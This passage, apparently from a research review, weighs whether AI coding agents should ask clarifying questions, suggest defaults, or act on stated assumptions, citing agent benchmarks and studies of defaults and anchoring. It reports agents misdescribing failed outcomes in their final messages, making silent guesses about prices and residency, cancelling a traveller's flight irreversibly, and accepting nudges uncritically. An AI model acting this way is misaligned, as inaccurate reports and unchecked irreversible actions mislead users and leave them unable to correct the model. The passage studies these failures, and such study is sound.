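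Convergence could also make it harder for new tools, even good ones, to find users. Ong and Vikati (2026) make this argument about Claude Code in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They gave it 2,430 requests, such as "i need a database, what should i use", across four small projects and 20 tool categories, without naming any tools. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the replies.

In some categories, Claude Code picked the same tool almost every time. It picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 152 of 162 cases, and Stripe for payments in 64 of 70. When Ong and Vikati separated JavaScript projects from Python ones, three Claude models had the same most frequent pick in 18 of the 20 categories. Redux, a well-known library for keeping track of an application's data, was not the main choice in any of 88 cases.

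These numbers show which tools the agent picked when asked to pick one. The study involved no users, so we can't tell from it how many people would have accepted the same tools as recommendations or chosen something else from a neutral list. It also didn't compare the agent with developers working alone, many of whom might have chosen GitHub Actions too. Ong and Vikati point out that they can't tell whether the tools picked most often are better or just more common in the training data. They also used Claude to work out which tool the agent had chosen in each reply. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may pick different tools.

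Claude Code did adapt its choices to the project's language. It chose Vercel to host every JavaScript project where it made a choice, and mostly chose Railway for Python projects. In 136 cases, Ong and Vikati found no main choice because Claude Code had replied with a clarifying question, such as how much work the system would have to handle. Recommendations based on the user's answers to such questions should vary more from one project to the next.

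Neutral questions would only partly solve the problem, because the model still decides which options to list. Claude Code mentioned Redux 23 times but offered it as a real alternative only twice, so a question with two to four options would usually leave it out. An "Other" field helps only users who already have something in mind. Some convergence is also useful, because teams that use popular tools can find help and hire more easily. The argument from scale is strongest when the options are about equally good and a shared mistake would do a lot of damage. It is weak in the renaming case, where the right answer depends on one customer.

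### When the user has no answer to give

The main objection is that a neutral question doesn't guarantee a considered answer. People who don't know or don't care will still choose something. The survey evidence supports this objection as well as the original argument, since interviewers who asked afresh got more reports of changes that hadn't happened. People in the online shopping experiment also gave some wrong answers when they saw no recommendation.

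Withholding a recommendation doesn't protect the user's judgement when she has no basis for one. If the agent asks the renaming user to choose between three ways of converting the old name, and she doesn't know any of them, a random pick will be the best one a third of the time. If the agent's hit rate is 0.7, she does more than twice as well by accepting its recommendation. The order of the options might also influence her, in which case the agent still steers her, but unintentionally and without giving a reason.

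A supporter of neutral questions can answer that the agent should let a user say when she doesn't know which option to choose. If she can answer "I don't know", the agent learns that she is unsure, which a random pick would hide. The agent can then explain the choices or give its advice, after she has had the chance to mention what she knows. This takes an extra exchange, and users who are embarrassed or in a hurry may pick an option they don't understand instead of admitting it. Economists who study "active choice" have examined whether it is worth making people choose for themselves, and a later section discusses this question.

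The agent can also avoid many of these situations by asking for what only the user knows, rather than for her opinion on a technical choice. She can't compare three conversion methods, but she can probably say whether her customer will send orders under the old name next month, and whether it would matter if a few of them arrived late. The agent can choose the method from those answers. If she has no relevant facts and doesn't mind how it turns out, the agent doesn't need to stop and ask her.

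## The case for stating an assumption and carrying on

In the renaming case, instead of stopping to ask, the agent could make the system accept both names, finish the job and then report, "I kept `cust_ref` working because software outside this project may still send it. I can remove it if you'd prefer." The user can reply at any time or not at all, and her customer's software keeps working in the meantime.

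People who favour this approach think that a guess good enough to recommend is often good enough to act on, as long as the agent reports it and the user can undo it. Even a question with a recommended answer interrupts the user, and a long task may stall until they respond. If the agent's recommendations are right 90% of the time, nine in ten of those interruptions only confirm what it would have done anyway.

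### Acting unless blocked

*Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on one of its earlier coding models, includes instructions for the model to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and complete a working version. OpenAI adds, "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". The model should finish either with an edit or with a description of what is blocking it and a targeted question.

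OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex, by contrast, encourage questions about important trade-offs. The difference makes some sense, since a question is probably less disruptive while Codex is still planning than halfway through the work. But a user who skips the planning stage may never get the question.

OpenAI makes exceptions for some things that are hard to undo. The model must stop at once and ask if it notices unexpected changes that it didn't make, and it must not run commands that destroy work unless the user has requested or approved them. OpenAI also says that it tuned these instructions on internal tests, partly for "bias for action", and that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. Automated tests often have nobody to answer questions, so instructions tuned on them will tend to favour making assumptions.

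An agent that followed the same instructions closely would probably keep the old name working despite the bias towards action, because OpenAI also tells the model to preserve intended behaviour and flag deliberate changes to it. The instructions on reporting are weaker. The model should explain what it changed and why, but OpenAI mentions listing assumptions only for code reviews that the user has requested.

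### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a rule for deciding between asking and assuming. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It works out which action has the best expected outcome on those probabilities. Then it imagines asking a question, considers each answer the user might give, and works out the best action after each one. The expected improvement from acting after the answer instead of before it is the value of information, or VoI:

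VoI = Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b*, *y*) − *V*(*b*).

Here *V*(*b*) is the expected outcome of the best action given the agent's current beliefs *b*, *V*(*b*, *y*) is the same quantity after the user answers *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability of that answer. The agent should ask only if the VoI is greater than the burden of interrupting the user.

Suppose the renaming agent thinks there is a 10% chance that outside software uses the old name. The table uses made-up numbers to show how many minutes the user would lose compared with the best outcome she could have had.

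| Action | Nobody outside uses the old name (90%) | Somebody does (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old name | 0 | 300 | 30 |
| Keep it working | 10 | 0 | 9 |

If the agent has to guess, it should keep the old name, even though it is 90% sure that nobody uses it. Removing a name that is still in use would do far more harm than keeping one that isn't, enough to outweigh the difference in likelihood. The best assumption to act on can therefore differ from the one the agent thinks is most likely true.

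If the user would answer correctly, asking her would save the 9 minutes she can otherwise expect to lose. If the interruption would take 5 minutes of her time, the agent should ask. If she is in the middle of other work and it would take 15, the agent should keep the old name and tell her.

The calculation changes if she can undo the step. Suppose the agent removes the old name in a draft, and she reads its note before the change goes live. Putting the name back takes 20 minutes instead of 300. Removal now has an expected cost of 2 minutes, and a question is worth only 2 minutes as well. But if she overlooks the note half the time, the expected cost of removal rises to

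0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 300) = 16 minutes,

and keeping the old name is the better assumption again. The case for removing it first and telling her afterwards therefore depends heavily on whether she reads the note. The case for asking depends just as much on whether she answers correctly, which a later section takes into account when it compares default and neutral questions.

The rule is much older than language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the value of information to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was a program that read an email and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling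 a meeting. The program did nothing if that was unlikely, went ahead if it was very likely, and asked the user if it was in between.

### Two tests of the rule

Horvitz's program made only one kind of decision. A language model can list what a user might want and possible answers for almost any request, so researchers have recently tried the rule on a wider range of tasks.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used four tasks. The agent had to identify an animal from a set of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, or buy a product after the researchers had deleted details from the request. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal, and the agent lost a fixed fraction of a point for each question. The researchers compared the rule with never asking, asking a set number of questions, letting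 the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also adjusted to the stakes. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the confidence method had stopped.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. On a mixture of animals and diseases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, it scored 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The model seems to have overestimated what it would gain from the answers. Dong and colleagues point out that the rule needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to set the penalty, and a fixed penalty doesn't account for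 whether the user is at her desk or asleep.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come closer to the third view because their agent also accounts for what happens if it acts first and the user corrects it. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where a user might have unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. After learning from a few example users, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences in the cooking tasks. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An agent that always asked also did worse, by around 6 percentage points.

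In one version of the factual task, the conversation ended with the agent's answer, while in another, a simulated user could reply with a correction. When corrections were possible, the agent asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. With every other method, that total rose. This is probably the best experimental support for acting first, since it suggests that replacing questions with corrections can save effort overall. But the simulated user checked every answer against the intended request and objected if it was wrong, and a busy developer may not check every note an agent leaves.

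### How well agents choose when to ask

Agents without such a rule tend to ask too little. *CONTRA* reports results on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, most of which leave out something important. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions it needed to ask, though about 59% of the questions it did ask were useful.

The method in *CONTRA* raised the share of needed questions to 37%, while the useful share fell to 50%. It writes programs based on two plausible answers to each possible question, runs them on the same inputs, and drops the question if the results don't differ. This is a rough version of the value-of-information rule, because an answer that wouldn't change the program isn't worth an interruption. But the method doesn't measure how much the difference matters, so a question about output format could pass as easily as one about a customer's software.

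More thinking doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason more, it asked very few questions. They suggest that models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers and don't consider whether to ask.

Some agents ask more often but choose their questions badly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email. A language model played the user, rewriting each request in the voice of a particular person and often leaving out details. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

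Some of the 53% may have been reasonable. When users asked to review the work before a final step, the agents usually asked them a question, mostly to confirm, and such questions will often repeat a known requirement. Even after well-aimed questions, the agents met the omitted requirement in only 10 of 33 cases in tasks that involved finding information, compared with 14 of 20 in tasks that involved taking an action.

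Li and colleagues then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before it started. On the rewritten requests, task completion barely changed, going from 43% to 42%. On action tasks where the original request was already complete, completion fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't part of the task. A real user would know her wishes better, but she might also make something up if an agent asked about something she hadn't considered.

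In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026), agents turned 50 written briefs for mechanical parts into precise specifications, and software then worked out where to put the material. When the main agent had to assume anything that was missing, it got 44 briefs right and delivered six wrong specifications as finished work. In five of those six, it had guessed a missing fact. When it could ask, it got all 50 right.

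The agent asked 59 questions to achieve this, and 45 of them were about briefs that already stated everything. Yang and Wang didn't check whether each of those briefs answered the question by itself, so some of the 45 may have been fair requests for confirmation. Still, an engineer would have answered 59 questions to prevent six errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. One wrong specification produced a part that was, by one measure, more than two and a half times as flexible as it should have been, and another left almost nothing to carry the load.

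A follow-up achieved a better balance by making the agent mark each value in its specification as stated or assumed and letting it ask only about the assumed ones. The agent asked six questions, none about a fully stated brief, and got 47 right. Writing down its assumptions may therefore also help an agent decide which to ask about.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. It added a small model that asks questions on behalf of customer-service agents. Before training, the model intervened about four times per task, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The training rewarded questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal, regardless of the stakes, so a question about a harmless detail could earn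 as much reward as one that prevents a serious mistake.

An agent that asks about things the user has already said wastes the user's time, which strengthens the case for stating an assumption instead. But stating assumptions relies on the same judgement as asking questions. If the agent hasn't noticed that a request leaves something open, it will neither ask about it nor report an assumption about it.

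### Whether users notice the assumption

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

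The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price of aquarium tickets. Two people noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. For a children's museum that showed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family did live in the state. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have assumed whatever took the least effort.

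The agent's log contained the information but was long and repetitive, so for the third study the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. They wrote these lists by hand, which probably made them clearer than an agent's own would be. Participants judged whether finished answers were right, sometimes with the new display and sometimes with the ordinary log.

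With the new display, people judged 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% without it. They also took less time to correctly reject a wrong answer, about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). One participant explained that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the result must be correct.

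With only twelve people, these figures are imprecise, and the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But the rise in misplaced confidence is a warning that a sensible list of assumptions, like a suggested answer, can make people trust work they haven't checked.

The study is hard to apply to everyday use for two reasons. Ordinary users would probably check less than the participants, who knew that their job was to find errors and could redo the task themselves in a browser. But the participants were also judging somebody else's task. A developer who reads "I assumed that nothing outside this project uses the old name" may recognise at once that it's false, because she knows that her customer uses it. Several participants said that the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work than in the study.

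A long list of assumptions could hide the one that matters. In Yang and Wang's study, the marks for assumed values appeared on all eight specifications that the agent got wrong in that condition, but also on most of those it got right. An engineer who checked every marked specification would have caught the errors, but would have had to check most of the specifications.

The user also depends on an accurate report. Li and colleagues looked at runs where the agent did worse on the rewritten request than on the original. The agent's final message misdescribed the outcome in 45% of such runs on information tasks and 26% on action tasks. The rates were lower for Claude Opus 5.5, at 24% and 6%, and for GPT-6 Astra, at 12% and 14%. In the failed action tasks, users were more likely to think the job was done if the final message was wrong. This comparison excludes tasks where the agent had rightly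 stopped at the user's request.

### Finding out too late

Even a user who reads every note may read one only after the agent has built more work on the assumption. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied a related problem by giving ten coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Each agent started every request in a new conversation, with the code it had left after the previous request, and nobody told it whether its earlier work was right.

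The agents completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A request failed about twice as often when it built on broken code, which suggests that mistakes build on each other. The drop alone doesn't show this, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 in a row only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. The agents rarely found their earlier mistakes. When the researchers asked them whether a piece of finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

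The "assumptions" in this study are undetected programming mistakes, not guesses about what a user wants. Wrong guesses of that kind could be even harder for an agent to find. If the renaming agent assumes that nobody needs the old name, it will write tests that use only the new one, and the tests will pass. All six wrong specifications in Yang and Wang's main comparison passed every automated rule check.

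When someone told the agent only that its work had failed a check and gave it one chance to repair it, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. A user who objects to a stated assumption gives the agent much more information, because she also says what is wrong. So it is important that she sees the assumption before the next request. An agent that works through twenty requests overnight may leave her twenty sets of assumptions in the morning, with the later ones depending on the earlier ones.

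Some steps leave no time for a correction. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a small change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking an irreversible step. In one example, the agent cancelled a traveller's flight and then discovered that it couldn't make the new booking. It reported this accurately, but the traveller was left without a flight.

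This view therefore depends heavily on the user being able to undo the step, and the agent has to judge whether she can before acting. That is fairly easy in the renaming case. If the agent keeps both names, the user can remove the old one later, but removing it now could break her customer's software before she reads the note. If the agent were deleting old customer records instead, its only equally safe option would be to leave them alone and ask.

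### What simulated users leave out

Most of the tests of asking and assuming used a computer program in place of the user, which affects the results in more than one direction. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. When the agent worked from the original request without asking, it succeeded. Tests like this can make questions look less useful than they are.

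Other simulated users are too helpful. If a simulated user reveals its goal no matter what the model asks, the model can earn rewards with vague questions, so Deng and colleagues had to use a strict simulated user in training. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people replaced simulated users in a customer-service test. The simulated users had been wordier and more polite than the people, and had given more complete information at the start.

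The gap is probably wider for suggested answers. The simulated user in Yang and Wang's study looked up each answer in a list of stored facts, so it could give the right one even when the agent hadn't offered it as an option. It wasn't designed to save effort or trust the agent's guesses, so it would never accept a wrong one.

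## How strongly defaults move choices, and why

Supporters of recommended answers and supporters of neutral questions disagree about how defaults affect users. A default helps when the agent is well informed and users weigh its suggestion sensibly, as advice. But if defaults sway users however little the agent knows, many of the agent's guesses will be mistaken for the user's decisions. Economists and psychologists have studied the effects of defaults for decades, mostly in choices about pensions, purchases and organ donation.

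### A pension default over time

The best-known field evidence comes from American retirement plans. Employers used to wait for new workers to sign up, but many now enrol them automatically unless they opt out. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares workers hired before and after such a change. Of those who had to sign up, about 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two months and 80% after twenty. Participation among automatically enrolled workers eventually reached about 100%. The default's effect was large at first but shrank over time because many workers signed up on their own.

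*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much employees saved, as well as whether they enrolled, at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. A projection from the first year alone, in the style of the early research, put the average gain in saving at 2.6% of income, but the full calculation put it at 0.6%. The gain was smaller because employees outside the automatic schemes raised their own contributions over time, and many people in both groups changed jobs and cashed out their savings.

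Fewer employees also accepted the automatic increases than earlier research had suggested. An earlier estimate of 85% was based mostly on people who hadn't opted out before their first increase was due. When Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions in 21 plans rose on that date, they found that only 43% of employees had let the increase happen.

A pension default takes effect if the employee does nothing, so it is more like an agent's countdown than a labelled option the user must still select. The employee also has years to change her mind. The renaming user may answer once and never see the question again, so the large early effect is more relevant to that user than the small lasting one.

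### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the share of people who ended up with an option was on average 27 percentage points higher when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for research of this kind.

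The 27-point figure is easy to misapply to agents because it measures the gap between two opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons with a question that made people choose for themselves. If the two defaults have equally strong effects, each shifts the result about 14 points from what a neutral question would produce. That estimate would be closer to what an agent's designer wants to know, although the two effects may well be unequal.

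The results also varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 cases, no clear effect in ten and a clear negative effect in two. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and seemed to work less well in environmental ones, perhaps because people care less about which product they get. If that is the reason, a developer will probably accept an agent's default more readily for the format of a log file than for something she has strong views about.

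### The dispute over publication bias

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option available. Defaults are one kind of nudge. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. A public dispute followed over whether selective publication had inflated this average, since researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that found an effect than one that found nothing.

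Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated how many unfavourable results had gone unpublished and cut the average effect to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and got roughly zero. The most relevant figure for defaults is the corrected average for "structure" nudges, which include defaults and other changes to the options or the effort of choosing. That average was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and it rose to 0.23 when Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study. They called the evidence for this group undecided, a much weaker conclusion than their title suggests.

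Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the corrections themselves. Both assume that true effects follow a bell curve around their average, so if that average is near zero, almost half of the true effects must be negative. About 91% of the published effects were positive, and the models attribute the shortage of negative results to researchers not publishing them. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

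Replication Index also calculates that, even under the two corrected models, true effects in the expected direction average 0.26 and 0.44. An average of zero can therefore hide real effects, but these figures don't tell a designer what to expect from a new nudge, because an average of only the positive effects has to be positive. A paper listed in New Economics Papers (2025) pooled earlier meta-analyses of nudges and related methods and found an average effect of 0.063 after correcting for bias. The unexplained variation was about twice as large as that average.

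None of these corrected figures is for defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies and found signs that any missing ones had large effects, but they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. The 27-point average could therefore still be too high. The pension data make it hard to believe that defaults do nothing, but a company that wants to know how a "(Recommended)" label affects its own users will have to measure it.

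### Three explanations

Knowing why people accept defaults helps show whether they are being sensible, which the size of the effect doesn't show. Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three possible causes.

The first reason is that declining takes effort. When Chile made organ donation the default, people could at first opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards. Chile later required a notarised statement. Rejecting an agent's answer takes only a keystroke or two, so most of the effort is in thinking about the alternatives. White et al. (2021) tested this in *The Limits of Defaults* by varying how long people had to decide. Across four experiments and some pilot studies, defaults had more influence when time was short and little or none when people had longer. A developer who answers an agent's question between two meetings is short of time.

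People may also read a default as a recommendation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) asked people to imagine choosing a country's policy on organ donation. Those willing to be donors themselves more often wanted to make donation the default. Other participants were told which default the policymakers had picked, and they inferred from it what the policymakers thought people should do. Sher and colleagues (2022) review similar findings and argue that it can be coherent to respond to the information a default carries.

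If people treat a default as advice, they should care who is giving it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person behind them. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) write that people who start thinking about the designer's motives may do the opposite of what the designer wanted. A user who suspects an agent of favoring its maker's cloud service might reject the recommendation even if it is good.

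The third cause is that the default becomes the reference point. People compare the alternatives with it, and the losses from switching seem more important than the gains. Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and Liu (2011) asked people to imagine that a builder had fitted their house with either old-fashioned or energy-saving light bulbs, and that they could swap them for free. People were more likely to choose whichever type was already fitted, and when they wrote down their thoughts, they tended to think of its advantages earlier. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) found that calling a policy the status quo made it more attractive, even when the label was arbitrary. An arbitrary label contains no advice, so this part of the effect is hard to defend as sensible.

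To compare the causes, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each had probably affected choices in each study. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied effort much. The raters also judged from descriptions of the studies and often disagreed. In a stricter analysis, the status-quo result was no longer clear.

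The causes have different implications for the three main kinds of default an agent can offer.

| Cause | Recommended option | Preselected option | Prefilled number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Matters if the label lets the user skip comparing the options | Also saves the step of selecting | Also saves working out a figure |
| Advice | Strong, because the agent says openly what it prefers | Depends on whether the user thinks the agent chose it on purpose | The same, though an exact figure can look like the result of a calculation |
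| Reference point | Probably weak, since nothing is chosen yet | Stronger, since another choice means giving this one up | The user thinks of other figures as higher or lower than this one |

Two of these causes can favor different answers. In the renaming case, the system already accepts the old name, so keeping it is the real status quo. If the agent marks removal as recommended, its advice goes against that reference point. If it preselects removal, the user may mistake removal for the status quo and have slightly less reason to hesitate.

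### Why a prefilled number is different

A prefilled number can also act as an anchor, pulling the answers of even users who type a different number toward it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the gap.

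Nobody could mistake a number from a wheel for advice, so people can't be influenced by it because they sensibly rely on it. An agent's number usually has some basis, so a user may be right to move towards it, but she will find it hard to move by the right amount. If the agent fills in 30 days for keeping the old name only because 30 is a common setting, the number isn't based on anything about her customer, but it may still lower her answer. To measure that effect, a company has to show different users different values, or an empty field, and compare the answers they submit.

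### Accepting a default to save thought

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*, treat accepting a default as a decision about how much to think. Thinking takes effort, and a default can make it unnecessary. They tested the idea with a game in which players lose points for looking at information, to see how much each person was willing to look. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, describe the game and reanalyse the results.

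The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket contains between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize. These numbers are hidden, and the player loses 2 points for each one she reveals. She can see how many points each kind of prize is worth. These values differ from game to game but always add up to 30. In half the games, the computer first offers a default, which is the basket that would be worth most if every kind of prize had the same value. The player can accept it immediately or decline and play as usual.

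An invented example shows when accepting the default makes sense. Basket 1 contains nine of prize A and two of prize B, and basket 2 contains four of A and six of B. Basket 1 is the default because it has more prizes, 11 to 10. If each prize is worth 15 points, basket 1 is worth 165 and basket 2 is worth 150, so a player who spends points to look inside wastes them. Now suppose A is worth 1 point and B is worth 29. Basket 1 is then worth 67 points and basket 2 is worth 178. For 4 points, the player could have seen how many of prize B each basket held and chosen basket 2, which is worth 111 more.

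In general, it is rational to accept if

*V*(default) ≥ *V*(own choice after looking) − cost of looking,

where each *V* is the value the player expects before she looks. Accepting is a good idea when the default comes from relevant information, when looking is expensive, and when the player's wants are fairly typical. The further her values are from those the default assumes, the more she should look for herself.

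The defaults clearly helped people earn more points. People chose a basket about 51% of the time when it wasn't offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. Their average earnings rose from 161 points to 175. Picking at random would have earned 150, and perfect play about 184. The money at stake was trivial, since 30 points were worth one cent.

People accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. They had to decide before seeing inside the baskets, and the prize values gave them only a rough idea of whether to trust the offer. Some of the language models that Cherep and colleagues tested accepted essentially every default and earned nearly 180 points, at least as much as people did, so a player could do very well in this game without thinking about the offer.

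The game does not show that agents' users should behave the same way as its players. The computer that set the default had full information about the baskets, whereas the renaming agent has read only the code. Every player could also see her own prize values, but the agent's user may not be thinking of her customer.

The user can even reason correctly and still decide badly if the agent's "(Recommended)" label makes her underestimate the risk. In the earlier example, removing a name that somebody still used wasted 300 minutes. Suppose she could avoid that by thinking for five minutes about who relies on the name. If she puts the risk at 10%, her expected loss from accepting at once is 30 minutes, so she should think. If she takes the label to mean that the agent has ruled out most problems, she may put the risk at 1%. Her expected loss is then 3 minutes, and accepting at once looks like the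 better use of her time.

### Defaults for professionals

Developers know their field, which might make them less susceptible to defaults than people choosing a pension. Doctors are a good test of this because they are also experts, they work with defaults in electronic medical records every day, and their choices have real consequences.

Patel and colleagues (2016) studied a change to the prescribing software at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. After the change, the software prescribed the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box to require the brand. The generic share of prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. Most of these doctors probably had no objection to generics and had picked brand names out of habit or because they were easier to find, so the default may have brought their prescriptions closer to what they wanted. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review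 of research on self-control, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. It also reports that openly announcing a nudge doesn't weaken it, so visibly labeling a suggested answer as a default wouldn't by itself protect an agent's user from being swayed by it.

A prefilled number is a tougher test of a default's influence because there is less agreement on the right answer. Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the default number of opioid tablets on prescription forms in two emergency departments. For each extra tablet in the default, doctors prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets to the average prescription.

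That average could mean that a fifth of the doctors accepted whatever number they saw and the rest ignored it, or that every doctor moved their own number a fifth of the way toward the default. An agent could remind people to check the field, which might help in the first case but would probably do less in the second. If developers responded as the doctors did, changing the default in the renaming case from 180 days to 30 would shorten the average answer by about four weeks.

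Experts can also be unaware of this influence. Northcraft and Neale (1987) sent estate agents and students to value a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. The gap between the estate agents' average valuations was 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for the students, so the estate agents were only slightly less influenced. Few of them named the asking price as one of their main considerations. An asking price contains some information about a house, so part of this influence may have been reasonable.

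These professionals knew the general subject well but had no single fact that settled the question. The renaming user has such a fact, if she remembers her customer. A doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to a drug presumably won't prescribe it just because its box is already ticked. Expertise may protect people from defaults better when it gives them a definite reason to refuse than when it gives them only a rough sense of the right range.

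### When another agent answers

People increasingly have one agent supervise others, so a coding agent's clarifying question may go to another language model. One might expect defaults to matter less in that case, because the supervising agent can easily read every option.

Defaults mattered more in the basket game. Cherep and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default basket almost every time, compared with 88% for people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human figure. Accepting the default was a good strategy in that game, as described above, so this result alone doesn't show bad judgement. The results from a second version are more worrying. At the start, the computer suggested a random basket and revealed the largest number in it. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it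 between 62% and 99%. All of the models earned less than people did in this version. When the suggestion came after a model had chosen, the model sometimes switched to a worse basket.

More recent models are still easy to steer. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a simulated online grocery. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories. In some runs, the shop preselected one of the two. Which one it preselected varied, so that without a nudge the agents would have chosen that product 50% of the time. They kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning turned off and 86% of the time with reasoning set to high. They responded more strongly than the people in the experiment this one was based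 on.

Reasoning removed the default's effect for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. But when the shop instead gave one product a badge for highest customer satisfaction, agents chose that product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. A "(Recommended)" label with a short justification is more like the satisfaction badge than like a silent preselection, because it gives the model something to reason about. More reasoning may therefore do little to make a supervising agent more critical of another agent's recommendation.

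The shopping agents also had no good reason to refuse, since their user hadn't expressed a preference between the two kinds of tomatoes and keeping the preselected ones did no harm. A fairer test for clarification would give the supervising agent a note saying that a customer still uses the old name, then count how often it accepts removal anyway. Newer models may well do better on it. Without the note, though, the supervising agent knows no more about the customer than the agent that asked, so its answer is a second approval based on no new information.

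## Whether people correct AI suggestions that are wrong

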